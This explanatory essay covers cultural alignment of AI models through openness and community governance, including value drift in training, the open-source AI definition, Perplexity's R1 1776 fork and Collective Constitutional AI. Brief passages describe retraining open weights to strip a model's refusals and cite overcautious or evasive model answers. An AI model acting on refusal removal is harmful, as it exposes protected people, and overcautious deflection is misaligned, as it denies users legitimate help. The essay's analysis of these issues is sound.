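# Cultural alignment of AI: open-source transparency and community governance

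## What cultural alignment, openness and community input mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the models behind most of the world's chatbots, and people almost everywhere use them. Much of what people ask has no factual answer, such as how bluntly to speak of a death or how far a grown son should obey his father. Any answer to such a question reflects values that a reader in Lagos or Lima may not share. Cultural alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour fits the values and norms of a given community, in the situations where that community encounters it. People who want to improve the fit have mostly turned to openness and community input. Openness means publishing the model so that others can inspect and adapt it. Community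 input can mean anything from giving people a questionnaire to giving them a veto.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic serves a region where most families speak a minority language. It is short of nurses, so it sets up a chatbot that gives health advice. A contractor downloads a model released by a foreign company and localises it, which means adapting it to the region's language, norms, institutions and laws. The chatbot's medical information is sound, but families object to how it handles some questions, although nobody at the clinic chose these answers. It treats the patient as the person who decides, while many households expect an elder to decide. It explains a grave diagnosis to the patient, when relatives would have softened the news or withheld it. It also treats an unmarried woman's question about contraception as routine, which her mother finds shameful, though the woman herself may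 not.

### Where a model's values come from

Values first enter a model through its training text. The developer chooses a very large body of writing and trains the model to predict it, and the people who wrote the text usually have no say. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that the big American companies typically train on mostly English text and hire American workers to rate the results, which is one reason to expect a lean towards American values. Some of what a model absorbs at this stage may be hard to change later. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a series of repairs that take increasing resources, and classes a value as "pre-train locked" when all the less demanding ones fail. Engineers must then resume the original kind of training on new text, which they select by scoring each document for closeness to the values they want. A small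 clinic is unlikely to have the staff or computers to do this.

A model fresh from this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They start with sample answers that show how an assistant should reply. They then use preference optimisation, in which raters compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers pick the samples, hire the raters and write their instructions.

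Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that sample answers influenced a model's values more than ratings did. They asked four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training, and had another model classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. After training on logs of real chatbot conversations, one Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration, a shift that occurred within the first tenth of that stage. When trained on an artificial set of task instructions instead, the same model moved 15 points towards support. Preference optimisation, the later stage that uses the ratings, changed less because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, although one of the three methods tested moved answers on climate change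 27 points towards support. When the team built pairs that did differ in values, training on the ratings reshaped the model.

That last result matters for anyone trying to fix a model by collecting a community's ratings. If the clinic asks families to choose between two answers that both treat the patient as the sole decision-maker, training on their choices won't teach the model anything about elders.

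Many developers also write a model specification, a statement of how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. Developers and users can change the defaults but cannot override the hard rules. Any employee may propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text, with public feedback as one of the inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the document as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training to generate artificial examples and rank responses.

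The constitution separates "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests it should only consider. Principals include the business that deploys the model and the user who types. Under such a rule, the grandmother sitting beside the patient in the clinic is a third party. The model would consider her interests but give no weight to her instructions, even though her household may expect her to be the one giving them.

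Next the deployer, here the clinic, adds standing instructions, such as to speak formally or to suggest that the patient bring a relative. If the clinic has downloaded the model, it can also fine-tune it. The system then changes as companies retire old versions and deployers rewrite their instructions or extend a tool to new tasks. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, argues that AI systems are never "finished" and that each such change requires governance decisions, so a community's say has to last as long as the system runs. A company that hosts a model on its own computers decides when users get the new version, but a clinic with its own copy can keep the old one for as long as it can run it. Families have no part in any of these decisions unless somebody gives them a role.

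### Fit is different from knowledge and fluency

A model can answer questions about a community correctly and still give advice that takes no account of the community's customs. For example, the model behind the clinic's chatbot might correctly answer on a test that elders often make medical decisions in the region, but then advise a young patient to make up her own mind.

A model's fluency in a language is also distinct from its cultural alignment. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write out the replies. They then compared the share of replies in favour with the share of real people in favour in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Among Google's Gemma models, better language skills went with a closer match in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, outside English, better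 skills went with no improvement or with a worse match. Newer systems have long since replaced the models tested, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models, but they do show that better language skills do not always go with closer cultural alignment.

Their definition of cultural alignment, reproducing the spread of opinion in a population, allows for disagreement among Danes, but it is not enough for the clinic. Suppose 60 families in 100 want an elder consulted first. A chatbot that deferred to elders at random 60% of the time would match the survey perfectly but still get 48 families in 100 wrong on average (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). This is why the broader definition concerns the system's behaviour in the situations where people meet it. A good fit also does not show that the norm is a good one, since the community includes the daughter who wants contraception.

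### Open weights, open source and transparency

The clinic's contractor downloaded an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights, even if the developer withholds everything else. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.

Open-source AI is a stricter idea with older roots. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, trace it to the free software movement of the 1980s, which held that everyone should be free to run, study, modify and share a program's code. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and in October 2024 it published one for AI. The AI definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable,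 the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A fork is a version of an open project that people develop in their own direction.

Developers need not publish all of the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data by what the law permits. Developers must share data that anyone may redistribute, list public or purchasable data along with where to get it, and describe in detail whatever they cannot share, such as medical records. The organisation's reasons include privacy, copyright, and the fact that customary protections for much Indigenous knowledge do not fit later rules on sharing. Critics reply that a model's weights are distilled from its data, so the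 data is as much a part of the "source" as the code. Members of a small community need the training text to check what a model learned about them, but a duty to publish everything could put their own stories and recordings in anyone's hands.

The Initiative's volunteers tried the definition out on existing models. Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among those that passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, both of them popular downloads, failed for want of components or because of their legal terms. (The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models.)

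Transparency means publicly disclosing how a system was made, how it is meant to behave and how people use it. It can exist without open weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but has released Claude's constitution for anyone to copy. Yuval Shany argued in an article, excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the document gives little context on how it is used in training and only briefly covers the company's more specific guidelines. A model can also have open weights without full disclosure. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose makers released the weights and training methods but not the training data.

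Paris and colleagues examined 98 uses of the word "open" across academic fields and found that scholars define openness by a thing's properties, by the actions it permits, or by the effects they hope for. Much of the argument about AI conflates the last two. The Initiative's definition concerns permitted actions, whereas cultural alignment is a hoped-for effect. A licence that lets the clinic change its chatbot does not give it someone who knows how to do so, or a reason to ask the families first.

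### Who is affected, and how much say they have

An affected community is a group whose members bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it or helped build it. NIST's *Appendix A*, part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, also distinguishes end users from the wider group of people affected by a system's decisions.

Welfare applicants in Amsterdam belonged to that wider set. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's Smart Check model. This statistical scoring tool used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, to flag applications for investigation. Applicants never operated it, but they stood to lose time, privacy and money if it flagged them wrongly. The city consulted the Participation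 Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, and in response cut the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, but the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, had a vocabulary for this half a century earlier. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result:

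1. Manipulation: officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees to win their support.
2. Therapy: officials treat the residents' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them.
3. Informing: information flows one way, from officials to residents, often too late to matter.
4. Consultation: officials collect opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance of acting on them.
5. Placation: a few residents get seats or advisory roles, and officials keep the right to decide.
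6. Partnership: residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone.
7. Delegated power: residents hold a majority, or a veto, over a particular plan or programme.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may alter it.

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. She thought consultation could be useful. In Denver, planners who wanted to teach residents to shop more wisely learned from them that the overpriced local shops also gave credit and cashed cheques, and the plan changed. But consultation alone doesn't guarantee that planners will act on what they hear, and the questions they ask limit what they can learn. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds for small children, but Arnstein observed that most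 of them had answered without knowing that free health insurance might have been an option.

In Arnstein's examples, real power came with money and staff. Residents in Philadelphia won five of eleven seats on a policy committee, over $20,000 a month to pay their own organisers and planners, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until officials had settled any differences with them. Under federal law, the council still had the final veto. Arnstein conceded that the ladder is a simplification, because there might be 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She also listed arguments against community control, including higher cost, fragmented services and the risk that opportunists within the community take over, and said they deserved weight.

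The most important distinction for AI is between the fifth rung and the sixth. Consultation, in the broad sense, gathers people's views to inform a decision that someone else makes. Governance authority is the power to make or block a binding decision about a system, including after launch. Amsterdam's Participation Council influenced the design of Smart Check but could not stop the pilot. Public disclosure did not give it that power either, although the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register set out the tool's purpose, data and human checks. The city official responsible for social affairs ended the pilot after Smart Check flagged more people than intended, did no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The job returned to caseworkers, who had shown a similar bias, so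 giving the council a veto would not have secured fair treatment either. The council ceased to exist as of 2024, according to the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam.

The clinic would be consulting families if it surveyed them about how the chatbot should talk about diagnoses. A patients' council would have governance authority if the clinic needed its consent before installing a new version.

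### The question and five answers to it

When people in one place build an AI system that affects a community in another, what does it take for the system's behaviour to fit that community's values, and to keep fitting as the system and the community change? Five positions give different answers:

- Open models are enough: once developers publish them, people anywhere can build local versions, including, as the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* puts it, models "aligned with different value systems".
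- Developers should gather public input widely and write what they learn into their specifications and training.
- Affected communities should hold governance authority over a system for as long as it runs.
- Communities should own the language and cultural data that models learn from, a view with roots in Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands, their languages and their knowledge.
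- Governments and law should settle the values, by regulating foreign systems or by backing a sovereign model, one that mainly domestic institutions build and present as reflecting the nation's language and culture.

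## The case that open models are enough

The clinic's contractor has already downloaded the model, and people who think openness is enough would say the hard part is over. The contractor can test how the chatbot tells patients they are gravely ill, retrain it to suggest bringing a relative, and install the new version without asking the foreign company. A second clinic, where patients prefer to hear the news alone, can retrain its own copy of the same model to suggest coming alone, so nobody has to decide which custom is right.

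The Hugging Face essay *Whose Voice Do We Hear When AI Speaks?* (2025), published on the website where many developers share open models, expresses a similar hope that communities could "adapt AI to their needs, rather than being shaped by systems built elsewhere". But it also urges developers to work directly with local libraries, universities and Indigenous organisations, so it does not go as far as the view that a developer's only obligation is to publish the model.

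### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this argument come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1970 he wrote that when a company, party or country gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The essay *Exit and voice in free/open source software* adds forking as another option. People who fork a program don't have to persuade anyone to accept their change, and they keep the existing work, which they would lose by switching to a rival product.

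Suppose the foreign company offered the clinic's region one of 50 seats on an advisory council. The council would have to agree on one default for breaking bad news, and the region would have to win that argument again whenever the company updated the model. A clinic with its own copy of the model can change the default this month without allies. People who are given a voice also often lack power over decisions. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, observe that online communities give users plenty of chances to express themselves but generally no direct control over policy, which is close to what Arnstein called placation.

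The option to leave may help even people who never use it. Many successful open-source projects have a single leader with nearly unlimited power. The article *Governance without rules* argues that the possibility of a fork limits how far leaders can abuse that power, because others can continue the work elsewhere.

Hirschman himself saw that when exit is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and those who stay lose their best advocates. If every engineer who speaks the clinic's minority language works on a separate local model, nobody may be left to press the big developer on behalf of the many speakers who keep using its chatbot. Open projects can reduce this problem because people can keep their own tools and still contribute to a shared one. According to the October 2026 article *Lia Rumantscha*, the umbrella organisation for Romansh, Switzerland's smallest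 national language, says its translation system helped the country's public model, Apertus, translate better into Romansh.

### What it takes to adapt a model

The most thorough kind of adaptation starts with further training on an enormous amount of text. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists several Southeast Asian models whose developers trained an existing open-weight model on another 100 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some of them in English. At about 130,000 tokens per book, the lower figure equals about 770,000 books. A language with a few hundred thousand speakers almost certainly has far less writing than that, so the clinic would have to rely on the later steps, which need much less text.

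Developers use this text to resume the model's original training, a step called continued pretraining. *Sailor* (2024), an early example, used 140 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text and 60 billion of "replay", general text mixed in to preserve what the model had already learned. Its developers trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 64 Nvidia A100 processors. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 8.4 × 10²¹ in total (6 × 7 billion × 200 billion). The processors would need about 12 days to do this at 40% of their top speed.

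Renting these chips would cost less than $60,000, even at the roughly $3 an hour that *Polyglot-Lion* (2026) implies for the H100, which is newer and faster. But a team may need several runs to find out what works. *Mangosteen* (2025), which presents an open collection of Thai text, reports that its team had 2,000 hours on H100s, worth about $6,000 at the same rate. That was enough for one full trial, and the paper describes the cost of computing as the main obstacle to learning how best to select and clean the text.

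Fine-tuning is much cheaper. The developers of Polyglot-Lion, a speech recogniser for Singapore's languages, made it by fine-tuning an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 783 hours of recordings. They used one processor for 48 hours, at an estimated cost of $81. Training a larger rival on 120,000 hours of speech cost an estimated $18,862, and the rival's average error rate was only slightly lower (14.32 against 14.85). Transcribing speech is a narrower job than giving health advice, and the $81 leaves out salaries and the cost of the recordings, but a small organisation could afford the computing.

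A community that wants to adapt an open model might have trouble finding people to do the work. The Swiss canton of Ticino hired a local company, Artificialy, to fine-tune the smaller Apertus model for translating official documents. *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, published by EPFL, a Swiss university that helped create Apertus, describes how the company trained the model on increasingly selective datasets, then on hand-translated examples and human feedback. On the company's own benchmark, the model's score rose from 90% to 94%, compared with 92% for an untuned version almost nine times its size.

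The Apertus team had models answer controversial questions in the character of many different people, which produced answers with differing values for preference training. Another model then scored each answer from 1 to 9 against a written charter, and training rewarded answers by rank (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). For instance, an answer that scored at least as high as eight of ten reference answers to the same question would earn a reward of 0.8. The clinic could do the same with a page of principles that families had agreed on, and it would need far fewer hours of human rating. But it would be relying on the judging model to apply "respect for elders" as the families mean it.

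Next, somebody has to check the result. *SEA-HELM* (2025) provides ready-made tests in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Filipino, but speakers of smaller languages would usually have to write their own. The canton of Ticino arranged for about 100 employees who need translations daily to try the tool and send in feedback.

Finally, running an open model requires suitable hardware. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* (2025) reports that one regional model with 32 billion parameters can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 671 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 1.34 terabytes, so it would need at least 17 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ticino installed processors in its own data centre so that confidential papers would stay there.

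A local copy also needs upkeep. When people ask Apertus's developers to delete personal data, the developers update their filters and release new weights. In the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they advise users to download the latest weights every six months. A clinic that follows this advice has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing each time, but if it keeps its old copy, it may be using a model trained on text that people have asked the developers to remove.

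### DeepSeek R1 and R1 1776

In one of the best-known adaptations, the American AI search company Perplexity modified DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, within weeks of its release. R1 was a strong reasoning model, but it avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. When Perplexity's researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect chipmaker Nvidia's share price, R1 made no prediction and repeated China's claim to the island, according to the technology news site eWeek.

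Some of the avoidance probably came from DeepSeek's online service rather than from the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through that service, using Mandarin prompts that asked for comments on 646 politically sensitive topics, and the service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. People who run the weights on their own computers avoid this kind of filter. But the habits R1 acquired in training remain in the downloaded weights, and Perplexity had to train the model further to remove them.

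Its experts first identified about 300 topics that censorship might affect. The company then put together prompts that tended to draw censored answers and trained R1 further, using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software, to respond more openly. It called the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The new version answered the Nvidia question with a financial analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

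Perplexity did not have R1's training data, so it could find the gaps only by asking the model questions. The data might have let it trace some of the evasions to the examples that caused them.

The model's page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes how the company tested it. Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. On mathematics and reasoning benchmarks it did about as well as the original. Outside researchers confirmed that the evasion had gone: in *R1dacted* (2025) they report that R1 1776 answered every one of their sensitive questions. But when they had two OpenAI models grade the answers for factual accuracy, one passed 41.83% and the other 37.5%. Perplexity had tested mainly for evasion, and a model can stop evading a question without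 getting the answer right. (The grades are not a neutral measure either, as both graders came from a single American company.)

If R1 had been closed, Perplexity could have complained to DeepSeek, put its own instructions before each question, or paid for fine-tuning if DeepSeek offered it. DeepSeek could have refused, or cut off access later. Perplexity could not have kept a copy of the altered weights or published them for others to use and change.

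Perplexity says that R1 1776, its fork of DeepSeek's R1, gives unbiased answers, but the company chose the topics, experts and judges itself. A critic might say that the fork merely replaced one distant developer's values with another's. I think the defenders of openness have the stronger argument, because the original R1 is still available alongside the fork.

 Both remain available, and anyone who finds Perplexity's version too American can retrain it in turn. The model's page lists 11 further fine-tuned versions.

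The harder problem is that people can use the same technique to remove refusals a community wants to keep. Suppose the clinic trains its chatbot to refuse when a relative asks for help reading a young woman's private messages, then publishes the model for other clinics to use. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

The clinic's own copy would still refuse, so patients would keep that protection there. Altered copies would not refuse, but Smith and colleagues describe research that judges openness by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. If a commercial chatbot or ordinary spyware would help the relative anyway, the clinic's model adds little risk. This reply is weakest where localisation has worked best, because if the clinic's model is the only one that handles the language well, a version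 without refusals gives an abuser help they couldn't get elsewhere.

Licences offer some protection too. Paris and colleagues mention Open Responsible AI Licenses, which prohibit certain uses, and anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 must accept an acceptable-use policy. Such terms may restrain a company that has a reputation and money to lose, but they are hard to enforce against an anonymous individual. They also conflict with the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

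### Apertus, SEA-LION and other regional models

Few communities could build a model from scratch, so the case for open models depends on someone supplying good ones to adapt. Apertus is a public attempt to supply one. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, along with its training code and the means to reconstruct its data. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 processors at a time, and about 40% of the text was in languages other than English. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) dates version 1.5 to July 24, 2026. This version accepts images and audio and can reason step by step.

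For controversial subjects, the judging model scored answers against the Swiss AI Charter, which the developers wrote. Its 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, and agreement averaged 97.3% among those who took a side. However, articles on preventing harm and giving clear, accurate answers would probably be popular in most countries. When residents ranked the articles by importance, they placed collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of them, among the lowest.

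The residents were responding to a finished draft of the charter, so the survey was a consultation, although the developers plan to open the charter to wider revision. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, applied the charter by judging how well each answer upheld Swiss principles. Outsiders know this because the team published its method, and anyone who objects can rewrite the charter, pick another judge and run the training again.

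People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. An Artificialy engineer estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus, told Ibrahim that full openness has a drawback, because it rules out some training data. The clinic might therefore have to choose between a model it can inspect completely and one that gives better medical advice.

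SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia run by the national programme AI Singapore, shows how exit works in practice. In November 2025, AI Singapore built the newest version on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's models, and it did not need Meta's consent. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) describes the switch. AI Singapore has since diversified its base models, and GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus.

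SEA-LION's developers have tried to adapt the model to Southeast Asia mainly through data and tests. For the 2025 version, AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and ran the evaluation, while Alibaba provided technical support. Alibaba had trained the underlying model on 36 trillion tokens, and the additional Southeast Asian text came to 100 billion, less than 0.3% of that. A small amount of later training can shift a model's values considerably, as Bhatia and colleagues found with immigration, but much of SEA-LION's knowledge and many of its assumptions still come from Alibaba's choices.

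Other models now overlap with it. In October 2026 the Indonesian technology company GoTo released a free model for Bahasa Indonesia and four regional languages and allowed commercial use, according to Yeo's *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* (2026). Latin America has Latam-GPT, a regional project led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. Defenders of openness hope for this pattern, in which several models serve overlapping populations and no authority chooses among them. But most of these projects have a government or a large company behind them. CIVICUS's *From Platforms to Commons* praises Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who build datasets and translation models for African languages, but acknowledges that such community efforts often lack stable funding.

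### People who cannot fork

Ticino's translation tool used to run on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The canton switched to Apertus partly because Mistral had not released its full training data and methods. The exit succeeded, and the canton's migration office stands to benefit most from it. The migrants whose papers the office translates had no such choice. An applicant whose residence permit case is harmed by a mistranslation can't take it to another office that uses a different model. Amsterdam's welfare applicants were in the same position, and so is the grandmother at the clinic.

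One reply is that others can test an open model on their behalf. A legal-aid group could download Apertus, run it on its clients' documents and look for systematic mistakes. But it would be testing the public model, and the canton's fine-tuned version might make different mistakes. To test the version that handles the papers, the group would need the canton to publish it or grant access to it.

A better reply is that openness makes the dispute local. A canton that controls its own model cannot blame a foreign company for the model's behavior, and residents can take their complaints to local officials, courts and elections. Defenders who argue this way claim only that open models are enough for whoever runs the system, while everyone else depends on existing institutions. Those institutions serve some people better than others. Most of the migration office's clients, for example, cannot vote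 in the canton.

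## The case for public input gathered by developers

Most people who use a commercial chatbot cannot retrain it, just as the migrants whose papers Ticino translates cannot retrain the canton's model. They get the behaviour that the developer has set as the default. Some reformers therefore want developers to change the defaults with public input. The developer would keep control of the model, publish a specification of how it should behave, and revise the specification after asking the public. If a developer changed how a popular model breaks bad news, the change would reach every clinic that had left the setting alone, including clinics that cannot afford a contractor.

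Developers are among the main advocates of this approach. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the premise that no one institution should define ideal behaviour for everybody. OpenAI accepts that users can customise a model, but it calls the defaults "powerful" and wants the public to help shape them. The claim about defaults is plausible, because changing one takes effort and requires knowing that the option exists, but OpenAI gives no figures for how many people leave them alone. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that worked with Anthropic on an early experiment, similarly argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale, the public needs a say in how models behave.

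Advocates also expect a published specification to attract more useful criticism. OpenAI argues that it lets people tell whether an odd behaviour is "a bug or a feature". If the clinic's families could read that the model should speak to the patient alone, they would know to argue with the rule instead of reporting a fault. OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make such arguments unnecessary, because intelligence does not determine which values should take priority. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to the principle that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, and the company proposes surveys as one way to honour it.

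### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether a developer could train a model on rules written by the public. Anthropic's employees had put together the constitution that Claude then used, and the company acknowledged that this gave it an outsized role in choosing the model's values. The team recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match them by race because the survey company's tools did not track it (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

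The team also screened people for familiarity with the subject. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people were confused and wrote statements unrelated to AI. But the filter also removed people who might be affected by AI but hadn't followed the news about it.

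Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and submit their own for others to vote on. The team supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and required people to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training could not fulfill, such as that AI should report illegal activity.

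The team next had to decide which statements would become rules. Under a simple majority vote, a large group could outvote a small one every time. Polis instead sorts participants into groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two, one of them nearly twice the size of the other. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

*group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)*

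Suppose 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 85% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The team's cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would have become a rule.

The team set that cutoff to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not from a theory of how much consensus is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas there and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had as many, because they feared that a constitution of a very different length might disrupt training. If Anthropic's staff had written a shorter document, the public would have got fewer rules. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

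The public's constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Two conflicting statements, one placing the common good above individual rights and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare, were left out because the groups had split over them. The clinic's dispute about whether an elder or the patient should decide is a similar question. When people divide over such a question, this procedure produces no rule, and the model keeps whatever behavior it learned from the rest of its training.

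*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the project as a step towards more democratic alignment but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern. Multiplying the scores reduces this problem for any group Polis detects, but does much less for a community scattered across the groups. If such a community made up a tenth of each group and all its members opposed a statement that everyone else agreed with, the statement would still score 0.81 and pass easily.

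The team trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, using Constitutional AI, a form of preference optimisation that Anthropic had developed earlier. For each prompt in a database, a grader model, instead of human raters, picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle from the constitution. The team kept the data, settings and random seeds the same, so that only the constitutions differed.

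The early versions were tiresome to use because the training rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness. One replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses, and the team had to rebalance the two goals. Anthropic admitted that its researchers might not have managed the training without close help from the method's inventors. This supports the case for developer control, at least as things stood in 2023, since a community could write good principles and still have nobody able to train a model on them.

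The model trained on the public's constitution was almost as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding, the public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution 72.4%. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. For harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that raters would prefer it about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference.

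The team also measured social bias by asking questions that leave out key information and checking whether the model filled the gap with a stereotype. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with especially large improvements on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. The improvement on disability fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but some of it could be due to chance because the team trained only one model on each constitution.

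The public model's answers to political poll questions resembled those of Americans less closely than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model had learned from the public's principles to be impartial, and so declined to give an opinion more often. On a survey-matching measure like that of Rystrøm and colleagues, this would count as worse cultural alignment. But it may be what the participants wanted, since people can prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics to one that agrees with them.

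None of these tests directly measured whether the public model followed its constitution. The team also trained both models on the same database of prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In a study published in August 2025, OpenAI instead asked people to judge particular answers and then tried to work out which rules they would want. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. They could explain their choices in their native language but had to be able to read English, which would exclude many of the clinic's families. OpenAI lists the English requirement as a source of selection bias.

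Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because reasonable people might disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four AI-written answers, most of which were meant to represent different opinions about how to reply. They also explained their rankings, rated some criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers, instructing it only to apply the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. (If the figure counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, random guessing would score 50%.) Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

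The figure compares people's views with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that some rules allow several readings, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced which reading it used. A ranker that already leans towards popular answers could make the Spec look closer to public opinion than its text is.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported each draft. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern with indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every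 response from a much larger group.

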